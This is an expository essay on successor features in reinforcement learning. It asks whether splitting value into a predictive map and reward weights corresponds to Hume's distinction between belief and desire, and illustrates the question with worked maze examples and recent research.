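# Successor Features and the Division Between Belief and Desire

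## Belief, desire and value in a learning agent

Successor features are a technique in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from reward and penalty which actions to take. An agent that uses them stores a prediction of what it will encounter if it acts in a certain way, such as how much food, how much water and how many steps uphill. It separately stores a list of weights that set how much each of those things is worth. To judge an action, the agent multiplies each predicted amount by its weight and adds up the results.

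Philosophers have long described human action in much the same way. On the Humean view, named after the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, people act from a belief about how things are together with a desire for how things should be, and the two are separate states of mind. If an agent stores its predictions of what will happen separately from how much those outcomes are worth, does it have beliefs and desires? And are its final ends, the things it wants for their own sake, found in what it stores about worth?

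### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the basic set-up as a loop between an agent and its environment. The agent has an internal state and a policy, which is a rule for picking an action in each state. After the agent acts, the environment sends back an observation, which the agent uses to update its state. Much of the theory simplifies this loop by assuming that the observation fully reveals the environment's state, so that s can stand for both the agent's state and the environment's.

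A reward is a number that measures how good it is to take an action in a given state. It covers only the moment. The agent's task is to do well over time, and the value function gives the total reward it can expect from a state onward if it keeps to a policy π:

Vπ(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … | s₀ = s ]

Here E is the average over possible outcomes, r₀ is the first reward, and r₁ is the next. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps from now adds 8.1 to the value of the present state. Murphy's opening formula omits γ because it stops after a fixed number of steps. An infinite sum needs the discount because its total may otherwise grow without limit.

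The average that defines a state's value depends on probabilities that Murphy writes out in full. The policy fixes how likely the agent is to take each action, and the environment fixes how likely each result is. The value of a state therefore combines how the world works, how the agent will behave in it, and what counts as good. A change in any of these can change the value, and nobody can tell from the number alone which of them changed. Presentations also differ on where reward comes from. In many, the environment supplies it, whereas in a diagram in Murphy's introduction the agent computes it by comparing its own state with a goal it holds. For an engineer this choice is mostly a matter of convention, but it matters more to anyone who wants to know whether reward is the agent's own concern or merely something it receives.

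An action's value combines belief about what will follow with desire for it, and learners differ in how much of this combination they compute in advance. Suppose a simulated rat at a fork in a maze can go left to cheese worth 10 or right to water worth 6, each two steps away, with rewards discounted by 0.9 per step. One kind of learner stores only the finished values, 8.1 for left and 4.86 for right. A planner stores which place follows which and what each outcome is worth, and computes the values when needed by running the steps forward. A learner that stores predictions remembers that left leads to 0.81 discounted units of cheese and right to 0.81 of water, but not the steps in between, and multiplies each amount by its current worth. If the rat eats its fill and the worth of cheese drops to 2, the planner and the predictor both compute 1.62 for left and turn right at once. The learner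 with finished values keeps turning left until new experience of the cheese lowers the stored 8.1 below 4.86.

Successor features are a kind of stored prediction, and Murphy's overview covers them under predictive representations, in its chapter on model-based methods. A finished value doesn't separate belief from desire, since a value of 8.1 could stand for a small reward nearby or a large one further off. The planner looks Humean almost by construction, because it stores the two separately. Successor features are the interesting case for a philosopher because an agent that uses them also has two stores, but its prediction is already a summary that discounts the future and depends on a particular way of behaving.

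### The Humean picture

Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that reason alone can never move anyone to act. Reason, he said, either traces relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, or discovers causes and effects from experience, and neither motivates action by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debts. Someone who knows that one thing causes another, but cares about neither, has no motive to act on that knowledge. The impulse, Hume wrote, "arises not from reason, but is only directed by it".

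Hume also held that a passion, a word he used for desires as well as emotions, cannot be false. A belief can be false because it is a kind of copy and may not match its original, but a passion copies nothing. A man's anger no more refers to another object than his thirst does, or his being over five feet tall. Hume allowed that people call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when it leads them to choose means that will not work, but he thought the fault in both cases lies with the judgment. This is the basis of his notorious remark that it is not contrary to reason for a man to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger.

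Taken literally, this undermines the comparison with a machine, because reward weights are numbers attached to descriptions of things and so have content, just as predictions do. But later Humeans restated the contrast in a form that lets desires have content too. According to Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, the most influential modern version is that the two states have different directions of fit: beliefs should change to match the world, while desires move people to change the world to match them.

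The usual illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man goes round town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list has butter on it and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and crossing out "butter" would not fix it. But if the detective writes down butter when the man bought margarine, the detective must correct the record. The phrase "direction of fit" is a later name for this difference (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Anscombe was comparing intention with observation, and other philosophers extended her contrast to desire and belief.

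Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, argues that nobody acts without a desire. Having a reason that moves one to act consists partly in having a goal. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit, and desire is the only state of that sort. The argument leaves open what people ought to want. Law, in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, describes the resulting doctrine as a strict divide, on which I need a separate desire before I act, whatever I believe. The full Humean theory holds that beliefs and desires are distinct states, that having one never entails having the other, and that action needs both.

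Smith later tried to replace the metaphor of fit with something one could check. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he proposed that when someone has a perception that presents a claim p as false, such as the claim that the door is shut, a belief that p will tend to disappear, but a desire that p will tend to survive and dispose its owner to make p true. The test seems suited to learning machines, since one can feed a machine an observation and see which of its numbers change, but Sobel and Copp doubt that it works even for people. If the perception amounts to a belief that not p, the account explains belief by means of belief. If it is a mere appearance, it often leaves the belief in place, as when a driver on a hot, dry road sees what look like puddles and still believes that the road is dry. They also describe Sue, who roots for the 49ers, an American football team, until the team starts to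 lose. Her desire that they win gives way to the facts much as a belief would, but it is still a desire. They argue that asking what *should* give way doesn't help, because that version must also describe the perception without presupposing belief.

The charge of circularity is weaker for a learning program, because its designer can specify the observation signal and the rule for updating each number without calling anything a belief. Sue's case is harder to answer. A weight that falls after a run of bad results behaves as her loyalty does, so a number can change with experience and still be a desire. How a state responds to new information is good evidence of whether it is a belief or a desire, but Sobel and Copp's cases count against using that response to define the two.

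Another doubt comes from states that seem to both describe the world and direct action. Ruth Millikan, a philosopher of biology and mind, gives the example of a honeybee that watches another bee's dance. On her account, the watcher acquires a single inner state that represents where the nectar is and steers the flight there. It does not infer where to fly from a separate belief about the nectar's location and a desire for nectar. Smith held that a belief with desire's direction of fit as well as its own would be incoherent. The two positions need not conflict, because what the bee's state represents, nectar in a certain place, differs from what it brings about, a flight to that place. Still, if Millikan is right, an animal can act sensibly without the Humean division between belief and desire, and the maze learner with finished values seems to be an example. Its value of 8.1 for the left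 corridor both represents the corridor as leading to something good and causes the rat to take it.

### Final and instrumental ends

Hume gives an everyday example of instrumental and final desires in *An enquiry concerning the principles of morals* (1751). A man asked why he exercises will say that he wants to keep his health. Asked why he wants health, he will say that sickness is painful. Asked why he hates pain, he can give no reason. He wants exercise instrumentally, as a means, and freedom from pain as a final end. Hume adds that, when asked why he wants health, the man might instead say he needs it for his work, work for money, and money for pleasure. This chain also ends, because something must be desirable on its own account if anything is desirable for the sake of something else.

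An instrumental desire depends on a belief, which helps distinguish it from a final desire. Hume wrote in the *Treatise* that willing a means is "only secondary", and that he becomes indifferent to an action once he discovers it will not have the effect he supposed. A man who exercises only for his health should lose interest in exercise if he becomes convinced that it is ruining his health. Such a correction would not change his dislike of pain.

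In reinforcement learning, reward is the natural candidate for what the agent wants for its own sake, while value also covers what it wants as a means. Some theories identify desire with reward, but reward could mark an agent's final ends without being the same thing as desire. The fork in the maze has a value of 8.1 only because it leads to the cheese; nothing good happens at the fork itself. A learner that stores only finished values fits Hume's account badly. After the rat has eaten its fill, the left turn keeps its old value because the learner has no stored belief linking the turn to the cheese.

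Humeans disagree about whether reason can find fault with final ends, the things an agent desires for their own sake. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) rejects the answer he gave in his 1994 book and looks for a better one in the nature of agency. An agent's weights could hold its final ends however that dispute is settled.

### Four conditions for a clean split

Four conditions serve as a working test of whether an agent with a predictive map (its stored prediction of the future) and reward weights (how much each feature of that future is worth) is Humean. Merely storing facts separately from values would be too weak a standard, because almost any program with two tables in memory would meet it. Neither Hume nor Smith stated the conditions in this form, but each condition has a Humean claim behind it.

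*Separate content* requires that the map hold information only about what will happen and the weights only about what the agent wants. This requirement rests on the difference in direction of fit between belief and desire. Hume drew a similar distinction between reason, which discovers objects "without Addition or Diminution", and taste, which gilds or stains them with colours borrowed from sentiment. A map that recorded some outcomes in more detail because they were pleasant would partly fail the requirement, since its content would depend on what the agent likes.

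Under *separate revision*, news about the world changes only the map, and a change of ends changes only the weights. This condition combines the claim that beliefs and desires are distinct states with Smith's idea that a desire endures where a belief gives way. It must apply to final ends alone, since everyone agrees that news can alter what people want as a means. Even then, whether an agent meets the condition can depend on how it describes the world. Hume remarks that he may desire a fruit for its excellent relish, but that his longing ceases when someone convinces him of his mistake. If an agent describes the world in terms of fruit, learning that it was wrong about the taste must lower the weight on fruit, so news has changed the weights. If it instead describes the world in terms of pleasant tastes, the same news lowers the number of pleasant tastes it expects from the fruit, and only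 the map changes. Both agents stop picking the fruit, but only the second satisfies separate revision.

*Free recombination* requires that the same map, joined to any new weights, yield the right choice for those weights. It draws on the Humean claim that neither belief nor desire entails the other, so two people can agree on every fact and want opposite things. But that claim implies only that any pairing is possible, and a confused agent could hold a map and weights that work badly together. The stronger requirement comes from the claim that action needs both states, with belief directing whatever impulse desire supplies. A good town map should therefore serve a thirsty visitor as well as a hungry one, but a map that an agent built while looking for cheese may leave out what it needs to find water.

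The last condition, *unique division*, requires one non-arbitrary way to divide the agent's values into map and weights. Hume took this for granted, at least for people, writing in the *Enquiry* that the "distinct Boundaries and Offices of Reason and Taste are easily ascertain'd". The condition expresses a strong reading of the claim that beliefs and desires are distinct, on which there is a fact about where one ends and the other begins. As the two fruit-pickers suggest, an agent might meet the other three conditions under one description of its memory and fail them under another. If nothing favoured one description over the other, it would be hard to argue that the weights hold the agent's real ends.

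## How value is factored into predictions and weights

Successor features grew out of the question of how an agent can use the value of one place to estimate the values of others it knows less well. To do this, it needs a measure of which places are alike. Physical distance is a poor measure because, as Vértes and Sahani (2019) point out in *A neurally plausible model learns successor representations in partially observable environments*, two spots on either side of a barrier can have adjacent coordinates and very different values. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, argued that generalisation from one state to another should depend on "how similar their successors are". He therefore described each state by a prediction of the states that follow it, which he called the successor representation.

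In a small example maze, an agent can go left or right from the start. Left leads to an empty room with two doors, X and Y. Behind X there is one unit of food and no water, and behind Y there is one unit of water and no food. Right leads to an empty room with one door, Z, and behind it there are 0.6 units of each. The trip ends when the agent goes through a door. The agent counts what it finds on arrival, with a discount factor γ of 0.9, so it counts the first room in full and multiplies what is behind the door by 0.9. It has trained with food worth 1 and water worth 0, and has learned to go left and then through X.

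### Counting future visits

With R(s′) for the reward the agent gets on arriving at state s′, the value function becomes

Vπ(s) = E[ R(s₁) + γR(s₂) + γ²R(s₃) + … | s₀ = s ]

The terms of this sum follow one another in time. The successor representation comes from sorting the same terms by place. The reward at step two is the reward of wherever the agent happens to be, so one can write it as a sum over all places, multiplying each place's reward by 1 if the agent is there and by 0 if it is not. Since R(s′) is a fixed number for each place, it comes out of the average and leaves a discounted count of visits:

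Mπ(s, s′) = E[ 1(s₁ = s′) + γ·1(s₂ = s′) + γ²·1(s₃ = s′) + … | s₀ = s ]

Vπ(s) = Σ Mπ(s, s′) R(s′), summed over every place s′

Here 1(…) equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Mπ is the successor representation, a table with a row for each state the agent might be in and a column for each state it might visit. If R is the column of rewards, the second formula becomes V = MR.

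That notation came after Dayan's 1993 paper. A reader's notes on the paper, headed *dayan1993*, give his formula as V = Xw*. The table X also counts the agent's current state, and w* holds the expected reward from each state if the agent's next step ends the trip.

An agent can keep a row for each first move as well as for each state. In the maze, the row for going left has a 1 under the left-hand room, a 0.9 under the place behind X, and zeros elsewhere. The only reward on that path is the 1 behind X, so the value of going left is 0.9. The row for going right has a 1 under the right-hand room and a 0.9 under the place behind Z. The food there is worth 0.6, so the value of going right is 0.54.

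The table M is a digest of a simpler one, the transition matrix T, which lists the chance of getting from each place to each other place in a single step when the agent follows its policy. Multiplying T by itself gives the chances two steps ahead, and so on, so that

M = T + γT² + γ²T³ + … = T(I − γT)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, describe M as a "compilation" of T, which keeps the totals and drops the individual steps.

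The superscript π stays on M because the counts depend on how the agent behaves. In a grid example from Carvalho and colleagues, an agent that wanders at random expects 5.97 discounted visits to a neighbouring square, because it keeps returning there, and only 0.16 to a square further along the way to a goal. If the agent instead follows the best route to the goal in the same grid, the second figure rises to 0.66.

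### From places to features

A table with a column for every place soon becomes unwieldy, and in a continuous space it can't be written down. In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) replaced the places with features, the things an agent may find in them. They acknowledge that they were not the first to factor value this way. In *The Successor Representation and Temporal Context*, Gershman, Moore and colleagues (2012) credit White (1995) with the move from states to features.

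In the maze the feature vector φ has two entries, food and water. It is (1, 0) behind X, (0, 1) behind Y, (0.6, 0.6) behind Z and (0, 0) in the empty rooms. The method assumes that the reward for each step is a weighted sum of the features met on that step:

r = φ·w = (food × weight on food) + (water × weight on water)

The value Qπ(s, a) of taking action a in state s and then following π can now be rewritten line by line:

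Qπ(s, a) = E[ φ(s₁)·w + γφ(s₂)·w + γ²φ(s₃)·w + … | s, a ]

= E[ φ(s₁) + γφ(s₂) + γ²φ(s₃) + … | s, a ]·w

= ψπ(s, a)·w

The first line replaces each reward with φ·w. The second factors w out of the sum, just as 5×3 + 2×3 becomes (5 + 2)×3. The third labels the remaining sum ψ, the successor features. Barreto and colleagues define φ on a whole transition (a state, an action and the resulting state), but the algebra is the same.

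The second line holds only because w is the same at every step. An agent that expected to grow thirstier on the way would need a different w for each stretch of the journey, so the weights could no longer be factored out as a single vector. Carvalho and colleagues describe this as a limitation for tasks that require approaching something at one time and avoiding it at another.

For the maze, the successor features take one line each:

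ψ(left) = (0, 0) + 0.9 × (1, 0) = (0.9, 0)

ψ(right) = (0, 0) + 0.9 × (0.6, 0.6) = (0.54, 0.54)

With weights (1, 0) the values are again 0.9 and 0.54.

Successor features agree with the successor representation here because the successor representation is a special case of them, in which the agent describes each place by a one-hot vector. This is a list with one entry per place, with a 1 for the place the agent has reached and 0 for all the others. The maze has six places, counting the start, so φ has six entries. The discounted sum of these vectors along the agent's path is a discounted count of visits to each place, so ψ is a row of M. For going left it is (0, 1, 0, 0.9, 0, 0), in the order start, left-hand room, right-hand room, X, Y, Z. The weight on each entry must be the reward for being in that place, so w is R, which here is (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0.6). Multiplying ψ by w gives 0.9, and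 this is the same calculation as MR.

One-hot features can express any reward that depends on where the agent is, but they need an entry for every place. Barreto and colleagues observe that only the entries that ever carry reward matter, which in the maze are those for X, Y and Z. Describing the maze by food and water cuts the three numbers to two, but it restricts the rewards that can be expressed. The reward behind Z must now equal 0.6 times the food weight plus 0.6 times the water weight. If the agent disliked Z because it was cold, no choice of the two weights could express that.

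At the other extreme, a designer could make the reward itself the only feature. Barreto and colleagues mention this possibility to show that r = φ·w can represent any reward function. Then w is just the number 1 and ψ is the ordinary value function, so the factorization still holds but doesn't separate predictions from preferences. Whether ψ contains predictions in any interesting sense depends on what the designer or the learning process has put into φ.

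### Learning the predictions

An agent rarely starts out with a table of transition probabilities, so it has to learn ψ from experience. It can do this because ψ, like value, obeys a Bellman equation, which relates the prediction for now to the prediction for one step later:

ψπ(s, a) = E[ φ(s′) + γψπ(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the state the agent reaches and a′ is the action its policy picks there. The features it can expect from now on are those it meets on arrival plus the discounted total it can expect from there. Until the agent has learned ψ correctly, the two sides disagree, and temporal-difference learning uses the gap to correct the estimate after every step:

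ψ(s, a) ← ψ(s, a) + η[ φ(s′) + γψ(s′, a′) − ψ(s, a) ]

The learning rate η, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error each update corrects. The update takes the agent's current predictions for this step and the next, along with the features it has just met, and returns a corrected list of predictions, one per feature. The error in square brackets also has one entry per feature, so an agent can be right about the food and wrong about the water on the same step. The familiar rule for learning values has the same form, with the reward r in place of φ(s′).

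Suppose the maze agent starts with every prediction at zero, uses a learning rate of 0.5, and goes left and through X on each run. On the first run it predicts nothing from the empty left-hand room, so ψ(left) stays at (0, 0). It then finds food behind X and raises its prediction for that door to (0.5, 0). On the second run it predicts food from the left-hand room, which is still empty, so ψ(left) moves to 0.5 × 0.9 × (0.5, 0) = (0.225, 0). Finding food behind X again raises the prediction for that door to (0.75, 0), so ψ(left) reaches (0.45, 0) on the third run and approaches (0.9, 0) over later runs. The prediction of food spreads backwards through the maze one step per run, and none of these updates use reward.

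Gershman and colleagues speed up learning with a short-term memory of recently visited states, so that one prediction error corrects several earlier predictions at once. In their example sequence, A B B B B A C, the first step from A to B strengthens the prediction of B from A. The repeats of B strengthen it further, even though A does not recur until later. When C follows A, the error turns negative and the prediction weakens.

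In large environments, a neural network replaces the table. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) describes a method that trains the network to reduce the square of the same bracketed error, averaged over a store of recorded steps. A copy of the network, held fixed during the adjustment, supplies the prediction for the next step. This method starts counting at the present state instead of on arrival at the next one, so the maze predictions would be (0.81, 0) and (0.486, 0.486). Both are 0.9 times their earlier values, so the agent's choice does not change.

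*Near-Minimax-Optimal Rates for Asynchronous TD Learning with Markovian Data* (Peng, 2026) bounds how much experience the rule needs when an agent learns from a single unbroken run through a finite set of states, and extends the bound to successor features. Apart from logarithmic factors, the main part of the bound grows with the cube of 1/(1 − γ) and the inverse square of the accepted error. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies that part by a thousand, so predictions that reach far ahead need much more experience. The number of features adds only a logarithmic factor, provided the agent updates all of them at every state it visits, so predicting water as well as food takes hardly more experience than predicting food alone.

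### Changing the weights

Now suppose the agent becomes thirsty, and its weights change from (1, 0) to (1, 0.9). It multiplies the predictions it already has by the new weights:

| First move | ψ (food, water) | Value at weights (1, 0) | Value at weights (1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (0.9, 0) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Right | (0.54, 0.54) | 0.54 | 0.54 + 0.486 = 1.026 |

The agent correctly turns right. Going left would get it at most 0.9, from the food behind X, since the water behind Y is now worth 0.81. The agent has not taken a step in the maze since its weights changed. A learner that stored only finished values would have kept turning left.

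The formula worked here, but it gives only the value of the *old* policy under the new weights. Because ψ(left) still depends on the agent's habit of taking door X, the same sum picks the wrong turn for some other weights. Carvalho and colleagues treat the recomputed values as a good first guess, which the agent can improve as it updates its policy. Barreto and colleagues store predictions for several policies and let the agent choose among them.

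A designer may supply the agent's new weights. Otherwise the agent has to work them out from rewards, which Barreto and colleagues treat as ordinary supervised learning. The agent collects examples of features paired with the reward they brought and finds the w that fits them best. In the maze, two examples are enough. If one unit of food gives a reward of 1, the weight on food is 1. If the mixture behind Z gives a reward of 1.14, food accounts for 0.6 of that, and the other 0.54 must come from 0.6 units of water, so the weight on water is 0.9. An agent that learns its weights this way needs some new experience of reward, but it does not have to relearn where anything is.

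### Why the two parts look like belief and desire

Barreto and colleagues themselves invite the comparison with belief and desire. They describe a value function in which the environment's dynamics are "decoupled" from its rewards. They illustrate a change in the weights w with an animal that finds food and water more or less desirable as it gets hungry or thirsty. In this example, w reflects "the taste of the agent at any given point in time".

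Carvalho and colleagues similarly describe w as "feature preferences", and *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems* (2025), which compares people with machines on new tasks, calls it a "preference vector". In *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026), the successor representation stands for "the dynamics" and the reward function for "goals". Dayan's summary of his 1993 paper doesn't use these terms. He wanted a better way to represent states, and later authors introduced the language of preferences and goals.

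The learning rule is better evidence that ψ acts as a belief than its label is, since a column of numbers can be called anything. The maze agent corrects ψ when it meets more or less food than it predicted, whether or not it wants food. Gershman and colleagues describe the error that drives such learning as a gap between "predicted and observed visitation counts". A belief should also change to fit what the agent finds.

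The predictions can also be useful where there is no reward at all. Gershman and colleagues show that the temporal context model, an established model of how people remember lists of words, learns a successor representation in the special case where each word appears only once. The states are the words on the list, and the model learns which words tend to come after which. M can also be used to compute quantities other than value, since replacing R with any other number attached to the states gives the expected discounted total of that number. M is therefore not tied to any particular reward, as one would hope of a store of beliefs.

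Barreto and colleagues also write that when either the dynamics or the reward changes, "only the relevant module must be relearned", which comes close to the condition of separate revision. If they are right, learning that a door has moved would change ψ, and becoming thirsty would change w.

But their account is more careful than the label "dynamics" suggests, because they write that ψ summarises the dynamics "induced by π", meaning the world together with the agent's way of behaving in it. Their examples of weights are not all tastes, either. In one, an agent makes and sells goods whose prices keep changing, and the new w is the new list of prices. A price is a fact about the market, and a trader can be mistaken about it.

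## Whether the reward weights are desires

The weight vector w can represent either a thirsty animal's tastes or a trader's price list, and the formula ψ·w works equally well with both. The two sets of weights differ in where they come from and in what would count as a mistake in them. The trader has to look up the prices, but an animal becomes thirsty without looking anything up.

### Where the weights come from

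In the simplest case, a designer sets the weights. According to *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one can evaluate a stored policy on any task that the features can express "by simply updating w". If the designer of the maze agent sets the weights to (1, 0.9), food counts for 1 and water for 0.9 until the designer changes them, whatever the agent encounters.

An agent can also fit its weights to the rewards it observes. *Noise Resilience of Successor and Predecessor Feature Algorithms* gives a rule for doing this one step at a time:

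w ← w + η[ r − φ·w ]φ

The agent predicts the reward from the features φ it has just encountered. If the actual reward r is higher than predicted, the agent raises the weights w on those features, and if r is lower, it reduces them. An agent with a store of examples can instead solve for all the weights at once by least squares, which picks the w that minimizes the average of (φ·w − r)².

Learning by temporal-difference error works differently, because it feeds the predictive map into the rule that learns ordinary values:

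w ← w + η[ r + γψ(s′, a′)·w − ψ(s, a)·w ]ψ(s, a)

The bracketed term is now an error about long-run value, equal to the reward plus the value the agent expects from here on, minus the value it expected one step ago. Each weight changes in proportion to how much of its feature the map had predicted. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, favour this rule as an account of the brain because dopamine neurons respond to the anticipation of reward as well as to its receipt. An error about immediate reward alone would not produce the response to anticipation. With an accurate map, both kinds of learning should arrive at the same weights.

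Tsurumi and Morita (2025), in *A neural network model combining the successor representation and actor-critic methods*, use the temporal-difference rule in a small grid maze. Their agent first learns its map by wandering at random without reward. They then freeze the map and place a reward in one corner and a punishment in another. After 20 trials that end in reward, they swap the two. Freezing the map does no harm here, because the swap changes only the rewards, not the corridors.

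### Rewards that the features cannot express

Least squares finds exact weights when the reward is a weighted sum of the features, that is, when it lies in their span. Zero-shot reinforcement learning relies on this. An agent trains without a set task and learns a family of policies, one for each possible weight vector. When someone later specifies a reward, the agent fits a weight vector to it, called a task vector, and uses the corresponding policy. Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025) state in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* that this policy is optimal if the reward lies in the span and the agent computes the average in the fit exactly.

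The guarantee doesn't hold for rewards outside the span of the features. Suppose that in the maze food alone brings a reward of 1, water alone brings nothing, and the mixture behind Z brings 1.2 because it makes a meal. No pair of weights gives all three rewards. A least-squares fit to one example of each gives weights of about (1.21, 0.21), which imply rewards of 1.21 behind X, 0.21 behind Y and 0.85 behind Z. The agent then values left at 1.09 and right at 0.77, so it goes left and gets a discounted reward of 0.9, although going right would have brought 1.08.

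Weights of (1, 1) fit the same examples much worse than least squares does, with a total squared error of 1 against 0.21, because they predict a reward of 1 for water alone when the actual reward is 0. But they give left a value of 0.9 and right a value of 1.08, so an agent that uses them turns right, which is the correct choice.

Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, report the same problem in simulated robots. High-reward states are often rare, and least squares fits all the states, so it can misjudge the few that matter most. They prove that the value an agent loses is at most the largest error in its fitted reward times the total difference between the states it visits and the states the best policy would visit. If either is zero, the agent loses nothing. An agent can therefore act perfectly on weights that get the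 reward wrong, as the agent with weights (1, 1) does.

Their remedy adjusts the least-squares vector to widen the gap between the fitted rewards of high-reward and low-reward states, with a penalty for moving too far from the original fit. Across nine navigation and manipulation tasks and five ways of learning features, average success rose from 28.7% to 35.1%, though on one block-moving task with one set of features it fell from 19.5% to 13.3%. Adding features did not fix least squares either. On one navigation task, its success dropped from 74.3% with 50 features to 9.2% with 500, while the adjusted weights still succeeded 79.6% of the time. Tu and colleagues observed the link between the ranking of rewards and good behaviour but did not prove it.

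These results make it harder to interpret the weights as a description of reward. The vector that describes the rewards best differs from the one that leads to the most reward, so a designer has to decide whether to choose weights for accuracy or for performance.

### The argument for putting ends in the weights

The case for locating an agent's final ends in its weights rests on four premises:

1. The agent's choices depend on the map ψ, the weights w and a rule that picks the action with the largest ψ·w.
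2. The map predicts how much of each feature will come and does not rate any of it.
3. The rule for picking an action is the same whatever the agent wants, so it holds no end in particular.
4. The weight on a feature gives its worth apart from anything it leads to, because the map counts whatever follows separately.

If the agent wants anything for its own sake, only the weights could represent that desire. The left-hand room in the maze is worth 0.9 because it leads to food. Food has a weight of 1, and no further prediction explains why, just as Hume's man who exercises can give no further reason for hating pain.

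Even if the map is neutral and no feature, such as "tasty", is already an evaluation, the argument still assumes that the number attached to food records how much the agent wants it. This assumption is at least natural for weights set by a designer. Nothing the agent observes counts against them, and the agent keeps acting to bring about the features with high weights, which is how a desire should behave under the direction-of-fit account.

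### Estimates that steer

Fitted weights behave differently, because the agent corrects them whenever they fail to match the reward it receives. Like the correction to the map, this one is an observation minus a prediction. If error correction is evidence that ψ is a belief, it is equally good evidence that w is a belief about how much reward each feature brings. The method of Rupf and colleagues makes this reading hard to avoid. As Tu and colleagues describe it, the agent keeps track of its uncertainty about the reward function and acts on the most favourable task vector that the evidence still allows. This is a sensible way to treat an unknown fact, but a person who is unsure what she wants does not usually assume the answer that would bring the most reward.

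The case of the football fan showed that whether experience corrects the weights cannot by itself settle whether they are desires. A better argument that they are desires starts from how they affect choice. Two agents with the same map but different weights can take different paths at a fork. An agent that learns there is water on the right will turn right only if it cares about water, but an agent that already knows this will turn right if its weight on water rises enough, without needing another state to make the water matter.

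In zero-shot agents, the weights are even closer to action. Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, write that the task vector "specifies both (approximately) the reward and the corresponding policy". *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) similarly allows the vector to encode either the reward or an optimal policy. The same vector both describes what brings reward and selects a way of behaving, much as a single state in Millikan's bee represents the nectar and guides the flight.

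A critic can accept all this and still deny that the weights are desires. On this view, the agent has one permanent desire, for reward, which lies in the rule that picks the largest value. The weights are only information about which features bring reward, so the agent wants food only as a means to reward. This account fits some possible agents, but not the standard one. The standard agent's rule picks the largest ψ·w even if w tracks nothing. An agent with a separate desire for reward would need some representation of reward apart from w, so that it could notice an outdated weight and discount it before choosing. The standard agent learns of its mistake only after choosing, from the reward prediction error.

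But something can control behaviour without being a desire. Spurrett, in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, describes the giant sea slug, which eats most animal matter it meets, including other sea slugs and their eggs. While it lays its own eggs, it releases a hormone that stops its mouth from moving, so it doesn't eat them. The hormone protects the eggs without the slug needing a belief about offspring or even a preference that overrides eating. Reward weights do more than this hormone, since they combine with any prediction the agent can make and rank the alternatives.

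Some designs also don't use w to choose actions. In the agents of Tsurumi and Morita, w only evaluates states. The agent chooses its moves using a second set of numbers, which gives each action in each state a preference, and w affects behaviour only through the errors that train those preferences. Changing w would not change the agent's choices until further training had changed the preferences. So the claim that weights are desires because they steer behaviour holds for agents that choose by ψ·w, but not for every agent that has reward weights.

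### Weights that absorb the map's errors

According to Russek and colleagues, one advantage of temporal-difference learning is that its weights estimate value with whatever map the agent has, even one it has not finished learning. But if the weights can produce good values from a faulty map, they must be compensating for some of the map's errors.

Suppose the maze agent's prediction for left is frozen at (0.9, 0), which represents food behind door X and no water. The food is then replaced with a unit of water, and only water brings reward, at 1 per unit. The agent starts with weights of (0, 0) and learns only from the total discounted reward of trips that begin with a left turn, which is 0.9 each time. It predicts a reward of 0.9 times the weight on food plus 0 times the weight on water, so only a higher weight on food can bring the predicted reward up to 0.9. At a learning rate of 0.5, that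 weight rises to 0.41, 0.65 and 0.79 over the first three trips and approaches 1. The weight on water stays at 0 because the frozen prediction includes no water. One-step temporal-difference learning ends at the same weights if the prediction for door X is also frozen.

Food has never brought the agent any reward, but the agent's final weights are (1, 0). Read as a list of desires, these weights would mean that the agent wants food and is indifferent to water.

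If the agent had fitted its weights to the features it actually met, it would have learned (0, 1), which accurately describes what brings reward. But with the outdated map, these weights value left at 0 and right at 0.54, so the agent takes the poorer turn. The distorted weights value left at 0.9 and lead it to choose left, the better turn, because the error in the weights cancels the error in the map. The errors stop cancelling when the agent meets something that its map describes correctly. If it is given a bowl of food, it expects a reward of 1 and gets nothing. This lowers the weight on food, which makes left look worse than it is, and the next trip to the left raises the weight again.

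A defender of the weights could say that the agent does want food for a while, since it would go for the bowl. Or one could say that the entry labelled "food" has come to stand for whatever lies behind X. The agent fails the condition of separate revision on either reading, because it changed its weights in response to a fact about the world, that water had replaced food behind a door. It did so because of its learning rule and the frozen map together, so the example doesn't show that every agent with reward weights must fail in this way.

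In *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, Shimomura, Kato and Morita (2021) build a model of addiction on the same effect. In their model, a habit such as going for a beer after work takes ten steps. Long repetition has reduced the map to one fixed number per step, the discounted nearness of the beer. The single weight starts at 1, the reward of the beer. The person then begins to resist, hanging back with a probability of 0.75 at each step. Each time the person hangs back, the progress that the map predicts doesn't happen, and the error lowers the weight. When the person reaches the beer, the reward is greater than the lowered weight predicted, and this error raises the weight again, so the positive prediction error at the beer never disappears.

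The reward for the beer stays at 1. If the weight measured how much the person wanted the beer, the desire would weaken on a slow walk to the pub and recover with the drink. Shimomura and colleagues offer this as a possible mechanism and support it with simulations, which are evidence about what the learning rule can do, not about what drinkers want.

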